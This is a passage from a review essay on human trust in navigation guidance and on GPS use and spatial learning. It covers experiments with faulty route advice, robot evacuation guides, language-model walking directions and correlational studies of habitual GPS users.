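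Even with perfect reports, drivers lost $10.34 a trip in Seattle, which they knew, and $8.67 in the unfamiliar New City. They asked the system for information about equally often in both places but felt more confident in Seattle, and apparently trusted their own ideas about its traffic over the system's reports. This supports the prediction that overruling guidance on a hunch about distant traffic usually loses time. Local knowledge can help drivers recognise an absurd route, but it will also lead them to reject some good ones.

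The Federal Highway Administration advised designers to keep accuracy above 71%. That figure is the accuracy when two of seven stretches of road have errors, and the experiment tested nothing between 43% and 71%. The accurate trips always came first, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the difference.

Ma (2006), in *The Effects of In-vehicle Automation and Reliability on Driver Situation Awareness*, tested something closer to turn-by-turn guidance. Twenty people drove through a simulated suburb with directions that were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate, either from a person on the phone or from a device with its own screen. They expected fewer errors from the device. Once it made some, their trust in it fell more steeply than their trust in the person, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the first few mistakes reduce trust more when the source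 has a reputation for accuracy.

### Following a guide that has already failed

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people recruited online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot lead them. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others wandered for 90 seconds or stopped where no exit was in sight. In one version, 106 people stood to lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, 129 people had to imagine an emergency they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

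Of the people a robot had led badly, about four in ten still said they trusted it, in both versions of the experiment. With money at risk, 70% chose the robot again, many of them out of curiosity or because they thought poor help was better than none. In the pretend emergency, only about half did. Recent errors therefore make people warier, but wariness may not change their behaviour when the consequences of a mistake are minor, as they are for most drivers who arrive late.

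The pilot studies suggest that these figures overstate how well people notice failure. Robinette and colleagues had tried other faults and dropped them because participants didn't recognise them. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept bumping into a wall, and people didn't realise that it was stuck. The drop in use thus applies to faults that the researchers had picked for being easy to see, whereas a silent failure by a navigation app gives the driver far fewer signs that something is wrong.

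The same Georgia Tech group got a very different result when it staged a fire, described in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers completed a survey in the conference room, and then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

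*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a main experiment in which all 26 people followed a robot, although half had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. They questioned it only when it made an obvious error during the emergency itself, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

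The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. A less alarming explanation is that the volunteers, mostly students in a university study, doubted that anyone would put them in danger. Another is that they thought a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting room and still guide them to a fire exit. These explanations are less convincing for the dark room, where the evidence against the robot's advice was right in front of the volunteers. A driver at the washed-out bridge has equally good evidence and usually more time, since she can stop the car and think.

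### Advice with a reason attached

One popular remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations. Google Maps now does this in a small way by noting the trade-offs between routes. An explanation helps people catch errors only if they can check it.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran another virtual emergency. A robot first led people to a meeting room by a pointless figure of eight. When the alarm sounded, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. The researchers varied what the robot displayed:

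| Message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The most persuasive reason was that the robot's exit was closest, but the two exits were equally far away. This claim roughly doubled compliance compared with the plain invitation, even though nobody in the room could verify it. Only the larger differences in the table are statistically significant, and the figure for no message comes from an earlier experiment. The empty reason ("because I am a robot") can't be distinguished from the plain invitation on these numbers. In a second test, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the escape.

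Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, gave people directions with reasons they could check. A simulated car drove itself while the participant chose the direction at each junction, the reverse of ordinary guided driving. An assistant suggested a turn and explained why, but about 30% of the time its suggestion was the opposite of the best turn. The faulty explanations contained a sign that participants had learned to look for, such as a mention of the weather.

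In the first study, 30 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was a sentence than when it was a picture with the important areas highlighted. Decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions leading to the suggestion, took longer to read, but people who made a mistake with one were less likely to make another immediately afterwards. This is some evidence that spending time on the reasoning helps, although the difference in format could also explain the result. In a second study, 60 people accepted more bad advice from an assistant that chose whichever format the user liked than from one that also considered how well the user performed with each.

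"This route avoids the toll" is a useful explanation for a driver because she can look for the toll booth. "This route is faster because of traffic ahead" is more like the robot's claim about the exit. It may well be true, but she can't check it while driving, so it mostly just encourages her to follow the route.

Trusting a system the right amount isn't enough either. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants checked a system's allocation of trucks, with accuracy ranging from 40% to 100%. They appropriately trusted the less accurate systems less, but they still checked less accurately whenever the system was imperfect. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because anyone who approves everything gets a perfect score when the system makes no mistakes. But people who reported more experience with path planning and AI algorithms also checked less accurately, which casts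 doubt on the idea that expert users will catch the system's mistakes.

Drivers may also mistake disagreement for error. *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024) gave drivers in a simulator real-time advice, including what speed to drive. Eight of the 16 said they would ignore the advice in some form because they had lost trust in it. One called a system "garbage" because it suggested the opposite of what they would have done. Useful advice will sometimes contradict what a driver would have done, so disagreement is a poor test of whether a route is wrong.

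### Directions from language models

The errors in these experiments were planned, but language models also make mistakes of a kind that ordinary route software seldom makes. In *Navig-AI-tion*, Lystbæk, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 12 people walk routes of about 600 metres with a phone mounted on a helmet. In one condition, they heard Google Maps' spoken directions. In another, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used the phone's camera to rewrite the directions around landmarks. A third condition added a sound that seemed to come from the direction of the next turn whenever the walker faced the wrong way.

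The model sometimes swapped left and right, despite a check the researchers had built in, and sometimes misidentified objects. Both errors confused the walkers. On one route with a dead end at an intersection, people with the rewritten directions went wrong there eight times, compared with three for Google Maps and none for those who also had the sound. Yet walkers generally preferred the rewritten directions to Google Maps, partly because Google's version used compass points and they didn't know which way north was. So people can prefer directions that lead to more mistakes, at least on a hard route. The numbers for any single route are tiny, and the model is now obsolete.

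Some mistakes by language models leave the route intact. *LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding* (2025), which tested written walking directions in places such as Bologna airport, found that the model often failed to take the walker's point of view and could, for example, put a landmark on the wrong side. The study classed 16% of the incorrect responses as partially correct because the error didn't compromise the walker's overall direction. It didn't test whether people follow such directions. A harmless error could make people stop needlessly, or it could teach them to ignore mismatches between the instructions and the street, even though a mismatch is their main clue to a serious error. Neither study deliberately varied the model's error rate, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how many errors people will tolerate.

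### Instructions and control of the car

Even correct instructions take attention that the driver needs for the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second look at a screen. A delayed instruction could also reach the driver after the turn. The model in the walking study took 3.3 seconds to respond, which Lystbæk and colleagues convert to about 4.5 metres on foot and 46 metres in a car at 50 km/h.

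Ma's simulator study gives some direct evidence that the levels of driving interfere with each other. On a simulated freeway, the quality of people's driving depended on whether directions came from a person by phone or from a device with its own screen, but their awareness of the situation didn't. The two sources differed in several ways, so the result doesn't separate the effect of listening from that of reading. Adaptive cruise control, which helps at the operational level by adjusting speed to the car ahead, also had benefits at higher levels. It reduced the drivers' workload and improved their awareness as well as their driving.

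In the suburb, drivers made more errors as the directions got worse, and these included disobeying road signs as well as missing instructions. They made the most errors when they had to navigate by map while answering a telemarketing survey. The survey was an added distraction, so this comparison can't show whether guidance is less distracting than a map alone. The errors do suggest that a wrong direction can do harm before the car reaches the wrong street, because the driver is busy working out what the instruction means.

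Experiments in this area tend to be small. *In-Vehicle Information System Used in Complex and Low Traffic Situations* (Jonsson and Chen, 2007) tested 17 drivers in a simulator, and *Using a 'value-added' approach for contextual design of geographic information* (May) had 16 follow typical satnav instructions along an unfamiliar urban route. Samples of that size can reveal a large effect on steering but would probably miss a delay of a few tenths of a second in noticing a pedestrian, which might matter more.

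### When the software improves

Suppose an app gives one dangerous instruction in every 1,000 trips and drivers catch 99% of them. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If $p$ is the chance of a dangerous instruction on a trip and $c$ is the share drivers catch, the rate of failures is

$$f = p(1-c) = \frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Now the operator makes the software ten times more reliable. What happens to safety depends on how much less carefully drivers check it.

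| Dangerous instructions | Share drivers catch | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 99% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 95% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 80% | 20 |

If drivers now catch only 90% of the dangerous instructions they receive, down from 99%, they miss ten times as large a share of them, which cancels the improvement in the software. If they catch only 80%, the better software is twice as dangerous as the old one.

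Drivers might check less as the app improves because dangerous instructions become rarer. Someone who makes two trips a day would meet one about every 16 months with the old software and every 14 years with the new. Checking can also cause needless detours. If she wrongly rejects a sound instruction on one trip in 100, she makes about ten such detours for each dangerous instruction with the old software and about 100 with the new. Paying less attention is then partly a sensible response to a better app, and reminding drivers to stay alert won't change these rates.

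How far the catch rate would really fall is unknown. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found part of the mechanism in a simulated air traffic task, where people had to spot aircraft on conflicting paths. They were more accurate with a correct aid than with no aid, but made more errors with an incorrect aid than with none, because the aid's answer had replaced some of their own judgement.

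Simulators are badly suited to measuring the rest. The 48 Seattle drivers made 192 trips in total. An app that gives one dangerous instruction per 1,000 trips would probably have given none in that many. Experimenters therefore raise the error rate to 20% or more, and participants soon learn to expect trouble. A crash in a simulator also hurts nobody, and the virtual mazes and the staged fire produced opposite results on whether people abandon a guide that has failed. Most importantly, participants are using the system for the first time that day. The Federal Highway Administration noted that four trips were too few to show the effects of learning and practice, and suggested repeating the experiment over several days. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice, however, concerns people who have used a nearly faultless system for years.

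## Experiments on what guided travellers learn

The driver at the washed-out bridge might have learned the way round through C on earlier trips, including guided ones. For about twenty years, psychologists have tested how much people learn about a place while a device guides them. The results depend a good deal on the kind of knowledge they test.

### How researchers test knowledge of a place

The simplest test of route knowledge is to take people back to the start and ask them to retrace their path. Researchers also show them photographs of junctions and ask which way they went at each. Testing survey knowledge requires questions that a memory of turns can't answer. In a pointing task, people point towards a place they can't see, and their error is the angle between that direction and the true one. Random guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees. In a sketch-map task, people draw the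 area from memory, and researchers compare the drawing with a real map.

Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025) used several such tests in Zurich for *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*. Forty-five people walked a route of about 700 metres with ten intersections on three days within a week. They followed a line on a tablet map that also showed their position. Afterwards they had to pick out buildings they had passed, recall what they did at each one, and estimate its direction and distance from the starting point.

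| Test | Guessing | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising buildings ($d'$) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| Recalling left, right or straight on | 33% | 54% | 62% | 67% |
| Average error in direction | 90° | 51° | 42° | 39° |
| Average error in distance | – | 126 m | 111 m | 92 m |

The recognition score corrects for people who say yes to everything:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

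Here $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of 0.69 could come from someone who recognises just over 63% of the buildings on the route and wrongly claims to recognise just under 37% of buildings that were not on it. For a score of 1.62, the figures could be about 79% and 21%.

So people who follow a line on a map do learn, even on the first walk. But it helped these walkers to know a test was coming, and some of what they learned came from having to find their own way back without the map after each guided walk.

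### GPS, paper maps and a human guide

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) summarises an early comparison that Toru Ishikawa and colleagues made in 2008. Sixty-six people had to walk to six places in a city, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. A researcher walked the other 21 along each route once before they tried it alone. The GPS users walked further and more slowly than the map users and stopped more often, and the people who had been shown the routes did best.

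The result on learning is narrower than it first looks. The paper's abstract, quoted in Nova's *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (2008), compares the GPS users' direction errors and sketch maps with those of the people who had a guide, not the map users. The guided group had also walked each route twice by then, according to Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). In Zurich, a second walk cut the average direction error by nine degrees. Ishikawa's team offered several explanations for the GPS users' trouble. Two of them, unfamiliar technology and a screen too small to show both the walker and the destination, apply much less to a phone in 2026 than a third, that GPS tempts people to look down instead of around.

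Münzer and colleagues (2006) compared guidance with a map more directly. Their walkers remembered landmarks and the route less well after following a device's step-by-step directions than after using a paper map, according to *Motoric engagement, but not decision-making, during encoding influences route memory* (Sivashankar, He and colleagues, 2024). In 2012 Münzer, Zimmer and Baus compared guidance displays and described a trade-off between helping people find their way and helping them learn the layout.

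Drivers seem to lose something as well. For *An exploratory real-world wayfinding experiment* (Ben-Elia, 2021), people drove their own cars to a destination in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, with either Google Maps' turn-by-turn guidance or a paper map. Guidance impaired their memory of landmarks more than their memory of the route, according to Ying, Dong and Fabrikant (2024), in *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators’ Spatial Learning Ability?*

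### Decisions, attention and the display

A driver who follows the app makes no decisions about the route, has to listen to a voice, and sees a map that rotates as she turns. Any of these could explain why she learns less, and comparing GPS with a paper map changes all of them at once.

Bakdash and colleagues (2008) tested the effects of deciding and moving separately in virtual environments. Some participants explored freely, some chose the way but didn't control the movement, and others moved a joystick while following directions. According to Sivashankar and colleagues, those who only chose the way later pointed to targets about as accurately as the free explorers, while controlling the joystick brought no benefit by itself. Chrastil and Warren (2015) also found that making decisions was what helped people work out the shortest way between places.

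Sivashankar and colleagues got a different result when they tested memory of the route. Fifty students in Bordeaux wore virtual-reality headsets and spent 40 seconds in each of 12 districts modelled on real cities. They explored four freely, followed a yellow line painted on the street in four, and watched a recorded tour of the other four. Immediately after each one, they went back to the start and tried to repeat the path, and the researchers measured the average gap between the two paths. The students did as well after following the line as after choosing their own way, and about a third of a standard deviation worse after watching a recorded tour. The recorded routes were simpler than the freely chosen ones, so difficulty doesn't explain why students remembered them less well. Still, repeating 40 seconds of travel straight away is easier than finding the clinic again a month later.

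These findings are consistent with each other if giving up decisions impairs survey knowledge more than route knowledge, as Hebblewhite and Gillett assumed. Someone who has followed the app to the clinic a few times may well manage the same trip without it but not know how to get round a closed road.

Divided attention can impair learning even when people make every decision. Gardony and colleagues (2013) had participants explore virtual environments while a voice gave them a message every five seconds, such as "Slightly to the right in 100 ft". With the voice, they remembered landmarks less well and drew less accurate maps. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that the messages gave the direction and distance of the target rather than turns, so people still had to choose their streets. The loss therefore probably came from the work of listening rather than from a lack of decisions. The yellow line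 in Bordeaux gave people nothing to hold in mind, which may be one reason it did no harm.

Attention can't be the whole explanation either. *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation* (2022) tested guidance by voice, by screen and by both together in a virtual driving game. Drivers later navigated more accurately after using both than after using either alone, though no better than after driving without GPS. If every extra signal took attention away from the street, using both should have led to the least accurate navigation of the three.

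The effect of the display is harder to isolate. A map that rotates with the traveller saves her from turning it in her head, so she makes fewer mistakes in following the route. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this rotation can also hinder a mental map, because the layout keeps changing orientation. Two recent trials in virtual reality suggest that giving people an overview often doesn't help them learn, so the lack of one may not be the main problem. Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025), in *This is not the way*, gave people cues to direction across a large environment and found no improvement in learning. Ding, Chan and Saunders (2026), in *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation*, let people study a street map before exploring a virtual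 city or village, and found no evidence that it improved how accurately they learned the layout overall. Neither trial compared a rotating map with a fixed one, so rotation may still matter.

### Brain activity with and without instructions

If people who follow instructions skip part of the work of navigation, a brain scan might show the difference. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, looked for this difference in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. Their 24 volunteers first learned the streets of Soho in London, from a study pack and then on a two-hour tour. The next day they lay in a scanner and watched ten films of walks through the area on routes they hadn't taken on the tour. For five films they had to work out the way to a destination and press a button before each junction to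 indicate the best turn, which they got right about 80% of the time. For the other five, the researchers instructed them not to navigate and told them which button to press.

When a film entered a new street, activity in the right posterior hippocampus was higher if that street connected to more streets than the previous one, and lower if it connected to fewer. The analysis recorded only whether the number of connections rose, fell or stayed the same. The link between activity and the change in connections appeared when people were navigating but not when they were following instructions. It didn't appear while they travelled along a street or when they chose a turn, and activity didn't follow the raw number of connections. People who had never been to Soho couldn't tell from the films whether the number had changed, so the signal probably reflects volunteers recalling the street network.

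The front part of the right hippocampus responded to how central a street was, but Javadi and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of centrality from that of other features, such as how far one could see along the street. At forced detours, activity in the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of options just beyond the next junction, again only when people were navigating for themselves.

Popular Science's *Navigating with GPS is making our brains lazy* compared the films with instructions to following a GPS unit. The comparison is fair within limits, but the experiment doesn't support the headline. The volunteers didn't use a GPS device, and the researchers didn't test whether people given instructions learned less about Soho. The researchers had also told the volunteers not to navigate, whereas a driver using the app can still think about where she is. The scans suggest that people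 who follow instructions don't call up the surrounding streets as they go. They aren't evidence that the hippocampus shuts down or suffers lasting harm.

### Experienced taxi drivers

Ying, Dong and Fabrikant asked whether years of guidance affect people who navigate for a living. They recruited 24 male taxi drivers in Beijing who had been in the job for about 21 years on average. Thirteen kept guidance on constantly, for about five and a half hours a day. The other 11 used it only when they didn't know the way, or never, and averaged 1.7 hours a day.

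No one had guidance during the test. Each driver watched two two-minute films of a car driving through Modena, Italy, three times each. They then had to recognise scenes from the route, recall which way the car went at junctions, and sketch a map. The researchers paid them based partly on their results. Meanwhile, an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and electrodes on the scalp (EEG) recorded theta waves, a slow rhythm that tends to strengthen over the front of the brain as mental effort rises.

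The light users got 77% of the scenes right on one route and 90% on the other, compared with 66% and 79% for the heavy users. The heavy users' maps also distorted distances more. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the directions between places on their maps, the overall fit of the maps, or their memory of the turns.

The eye tracker recorded no significant difference in how the groups looked at the films, although it gave usable data for only 17 drivers on the first route and 15 on the second. Their theta waves did differ, with relative power at one electrode of 0.13 in the heavy users and 0.07 in the light users on the second viewing of the first route. The light users' level jumped at intersections, where the useful information is, while the heavy users' stayed high throughout. Ying and colleagues infer that both groups saw the same things but the heavy users had more trouble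 storing them. Scalp electrodes pick up very little from the hippocampus, so these recordings can't confirm that it was less active in the heavy users.

Ying and colleagues conclude that dependence on guidance impairs memory for landmarks and layout but not for routes, but the scores don't support so sharp a distinction. Heavy users scored 9 and 11 percentage points lower on the turns, about the same as their 11-point deficit on scenes, though the scores for turns varied more from driver to driver. A group of 24 is small enough that a test could miss a real difference of that size or find a false one. Two of the five measures of memory showed statistically significant differences, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.045, but neither would meet the 0.01 threshold set by a standard correction for five tests.

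Even if the differences are real, guidance may not have caused them. The drivers chose how much to use it, and a driver who had always found new streets hard to remember had more reason to leave it on. The groups gave similar answers about their sense of direction, but only after an average of eight years with navigation systems, so the answers can't establish that the groups started out equal. The heavy users were also about four years older. The study does make it doubtful that two decades of professional driving guarantee a good memory for new streets. Ying and colleagues recommend tracking the same people over time, which would help show whether the poor memory or the heavy use came first.

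### Guidance designed to teach

If a lack of decisions is part of the problem, a designer could tell people where the destination is and let them choose the route. Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking GPS navigation*, tested this on Microsoft's campus with the company's Soundscape app. Walkers with headphones heard a continuous clip-clop that seemed to come from the destination, plus a "ting" whenever they faced within 22.5 degrees of it. A comparison group got spoken turn-by-turn directions. All 53 participants had to find five places, such as a volleyball court and a hidden door. About half were interns with less than three weeks on the campus, and the rest were employees with at least six months there.

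| Average error afterwards | Newcomers, turn directions | Newcomers, beacon | Employees, turn directions | Employees, beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Placing the five sites on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

The beacon roughly halved two types of error among the newcomers. It did little for the employees, who presumably already had a fair mental map. People walked no further with the beacon, averaging about 2.3 kilometres with both methods.

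There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Clemenson and colleagues calculated that they needed 80 participants. An experimenter also read the turn directions aloud, because navigation apps weren't precise enough for the campus paths. The beacon constantly indicated the direction of each destination, which is close to what the pointing task measures, so some of the gain may come from that information rather than from choosing a path. Yüksel's null result for directional cues is weak evidence against this, though a cue in a virtual world is quite different from a sound to walk towards. The study also compared the beacon with turn directions, not with walking unaided. Gardony's participants, who also heard the direction and distance of their target, learned less than they did with no aid, so people could easily learn more with a beacon than with turn directions but less than they would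 unaided.

A beacon is of limited use to a driver, who has to deal with one-way streets and can't stop to listen. A smaller change is to keep the route and say more about the surroundings. Krukar, Anacta and Schwering (2020), in *The effect of orientation instructions on the recall and reuse*, compared turn-by-turn instructions with ones meant to orient people in the wider area. When presented visually, the orienting instructions helped people recall landmarks and draw better sketch maps, without weakening their memory of the route. Gramann's group, in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* (2017), found that richer driving instructions helped people learn without setting out to. That is closer to an ordinary commute than a study whose participants expect to be tested. Google Maps' new landmark directions mention some of the surroundings, but naming a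 restaurant only to mark a turn doesn't show the driver where the turn is in the city.

Designers can also let travellers do some of the planning. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* (Ishikawa and Takahashi, 2014), people whose tool displayed a route simply followed it, and they remembered the scenes along the way less well than people who had a paper map with no route marked. "Free Choice Navigation", a proposal that Savino and colleagues describe, would let walkers choose their way at most junctions and would give instructions only where needed. Its inventors showed in a computer simulation that users would still reliably arrive, but the simulation had no human walkers and so did not test learning.

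Savino and colleagues ran a field trial with 195 pedestrians, far more than most trials in this area. Some used turn-by-turn navigation, and others used only a route preview, a map with the route drawn on it and no instructions. The two groups didn't differ significantly in wrong turns, glances at the phone, or how well they could draw the route afterwards. People using the preview have to match the map to the street and time their own turns, but the software still chooses the route. The result suggests that following a ready-made route on a map may involve people too little to improve learning much, although a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small benefit. In a separate survey of 222 people, 76% preferred the preview in places they knew.

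More ambitious designs are still only proposals. *Towards neuroadaptive navigation assistance to reduce spatial de-skilling* (Fabrikant, 2024) describes maps that would monitor users' mental load and attention in real time and adjust what they display, so that users keep learning without slowing down.

### Learning a place and keeping the ability

Suppose two drivers leave a clinic with dead phones, and neither can remember the way home. The first paid no attention on the way there because she was relying on the app, but she could learn the route tomorrow if she tried. Only the second has lost an ability, because she watched every street carefully and still can't piece the trip together, which she could have done easily ten years ago.

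Nearly all the trials with voices, maps and beacons measure the inattentive driver's problem, which is failing to learn a new place. That can happen in a single session, but an hour of guidance is very unlikely to weaken a skill people have had since childhood. Not learning a neighbourhood can also be sensible for someone who will never go back. It leads to deskilling only if the missed practice accumulates. Detecting that takes an experiment lasting months, like the one that would test Krakauer's model, with unaided tests in places the participants have never seen.

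The Beijing drivers took the right kind of test, but they took it only once, as did people in other comparisons of heavy and light users. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, judged 69% of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. The link between heavy use and poorer learning also depends on the person and the task. Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026), in *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy*, had 45 people walk two unfamiliar routes on three days, with a mobile map or behind an experimenter. Habitual users learned the routes less well only if they normally navigated by picturing a map, and they learned the layout less well only when they were using the mobile map.

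## Surveys and follow-up studies of habitual users

Most studies of long-term GPS use compare how much people say they use it with how well they do on tests of navigating without it. This covers years of ordinary driving, which a single session can't. But the participants, like the Beijing taxi drivers, chose how much to use GPS, so poor navigation could cause heavy use as well as result from it.

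### Fifty drivers in Montreal

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, which Dahmani and Bohbot published in 2020, is one of the few studies to test the same people twice. It began with 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Experimenters estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use by asking how many hours a week they used it and how this had changed over the years. One questionnaire measured reliance, meaning how often they used GPS in various situations. Another measured their sense of dependence, with statements such as "I feel anxious when driving without a GPS".

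The memory tests took place in two virtual mazes. In the first, 12 paths led out from a central platform in six neighbouring pairs, with pyramids, mountains and trees in the background. One path in each pair led to an object. Once people had learned which, the researchers put the paths into new pairs. Someone who remembered that an object was a bit to the right of the pyramids could still find it, while someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. In the second maze, people collected objects from eight paths, drew a map of the maze, and explained how they had remembered the way.

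People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on five of the 11 measures, including the maps they drew and the number of landmarks they noticed. The correlations ran from −0.20 to −0.26, so hours of use accounted for 4% to 7% of the differences between people on each measure. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals because they had predicted the direction of the effect. In a sample of 50, a correlation must be about 0.28 or stronger to be statistically significant in a conventional two-sided test, and all five were weaker than that.

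About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back. They hadn't planned a follow-up, many of the students had moved away, and only 13 people came. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime tended to draw worse maps than their earlier scores predicted (r = −0.52). They also tended to do worse on the second trial with the new pairs of paths (r = −0.68), though the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10. On the first trial with the new pairs, before anyone could learn from a mistake, the correlation was 0.05. With only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can create or hide a strong correlation.

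Dahmani and Bohbot argue that poor navigators did not simply use GPS more, since heavier users in the full sample did not rate their own sense of direction lower (r = 0.07 for lifetime hours and −0.01 for reliance). This argument only works if self-ratings identify the people who do badly in the mazes, and they didn't. The ratings had no significant link with any score in the second maze. In the first, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but made more errors once the pairs changed. A driver who takes little interest in her surroundings might use GPS a lot and remember mazes badly without thinking of herself as a poor navigator.

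People who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower (r = −0.58), as would be expected if they were compensating for a weakness, and the researchers adjusted for this statistically. In the follow-up, they checked whether people who used GPS more had come to rate their sense of direction lower. The correlation was 0.29, but its interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, nearly the full range a correlation can take, so the check rules out almost nothing.

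Estimates of lifetime hours are also hard to trust, because few people can say how much they used GPS eight years ago. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, had 217 people in Canada and Australia estimate their Google Maps use every evening for two weeks. The estimates agreed well with the phones' own logs (r = 0.79), and people overestimated by only about three minutes a day. But remembering one day's use is much easier than remembering a decade's. Random errors in recall would make a real association look weaker, while errors that depend on how people see themselves could create an association where none exists.

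Logged use had no significant link with self-rated sense of direction, but it did correlate with distance travelled. Lifetime hours of use in the Montreal study may have been unrelated to sense of direction because hours partly measure how much someone travels.

### Larger samples

A study of several hundred people should be able to detect whether heavy reliance does much damage to wayfinding. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) gave about 820 people in the United States six of the seven questions from the Montreal reliance scale, then had them play Sea Hero Quest, a phone game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real cities. Players study a map with numbered checkpoints, close it, and steer a boat to the checkpoints from memory. The score is the distance they cover over four levels, adjusted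 for their boat handling on a practice level, so a lower score is better.

People who relied on GPS more did no worse. Heavier users took very slightly shorter routes, but the difference was not significant (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.35), and reliance accounted for less than 1% of the differences in performance. Yavuz and colleagues give two results for whether the effect of reliance differs by gender, one significant (p = 0.03) and one not (p = 0.08). They describe the association as stronger in women, but even the significant result is very small.

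The two studies tested different abilities, so both could be right. People do better in the mazes if they notice where an object lies relative to landmarks, while players of the boat game must remember a map after one look, on levels with few landmarks. Guidance might make people less observant without making them worse at using a map. This is consistent with the finding that Beijing taxi drivers who used guidance constantly recognised fewer scenes. But the Montreal correlations are weak enough that chance could have produced several of them. The study with the larger sample deserves more weight on the broader claim that GPS users lose the ability to find their way.

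Most people also don't use guidance all the time. For *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered studies, publishing their plans before collecting data. The 249 participants across both studies were mostly students aged about 19 or 20. They reported how often they used GPS for turn-by-turn directions, planning a route beforehand, estimating time and traffic, and finding services such as petrol stations. The most common use was estimating time and traffic, which requires information that even someone who remembered every street wouldn't have.

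Respondents also reported using every function less in places they knew better. People with a poor sense of direction used GPS more overall, but they reduced their use in familiar places about as much as everyone else. These are self-reports, although they did not correlate significantly with a scale that measures the tendency to give socially acceptable answers. If they are accurate, users who always follow guidance, on whom Hebblewhite and Gillett based their argument about opting out, are less common than the argument suggests. Someone who switches off the directions on her regular trips still practises navigating there, but she loses practice at learning new places, where she uses guidance most.

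Topete and colleagues also tested 61 of the participants in person. These participants followed guided routes through a virtual campus, then pointed to its eight named buildings and placed them on a map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (r = −0.34). Those who used turn-by-turn directions more often also tended to do worse, but not significantly (r = −0.23). If following directions causes the worse performance, how often people follow them should predict performance at least as well as how dependent they feel. But a sample of 61 is too small to show whether the two correlations differ, and the question about frequency allowed only three answers, "never", "sometimes" and "often/always".

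### The pooled evidence

Miola and colleagues searched the literature in December 2022 and found 23 studies of GPS use and navigation, 18 of which had data they could pool.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% interval | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | 3% |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 6% |
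| Wayfinding | +0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | under 1% |

These associations are too small for anyone to guess from a driver's scores whether she uses an app. With a correlation of −0.18, if two people are picked at random, the one who uses GPS more will know the environment less well about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if GPS use and knowledge of the environment were unrelated. (For quantities that follow bell curves, the chance is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\arcsin(0.18)/\pi$.)

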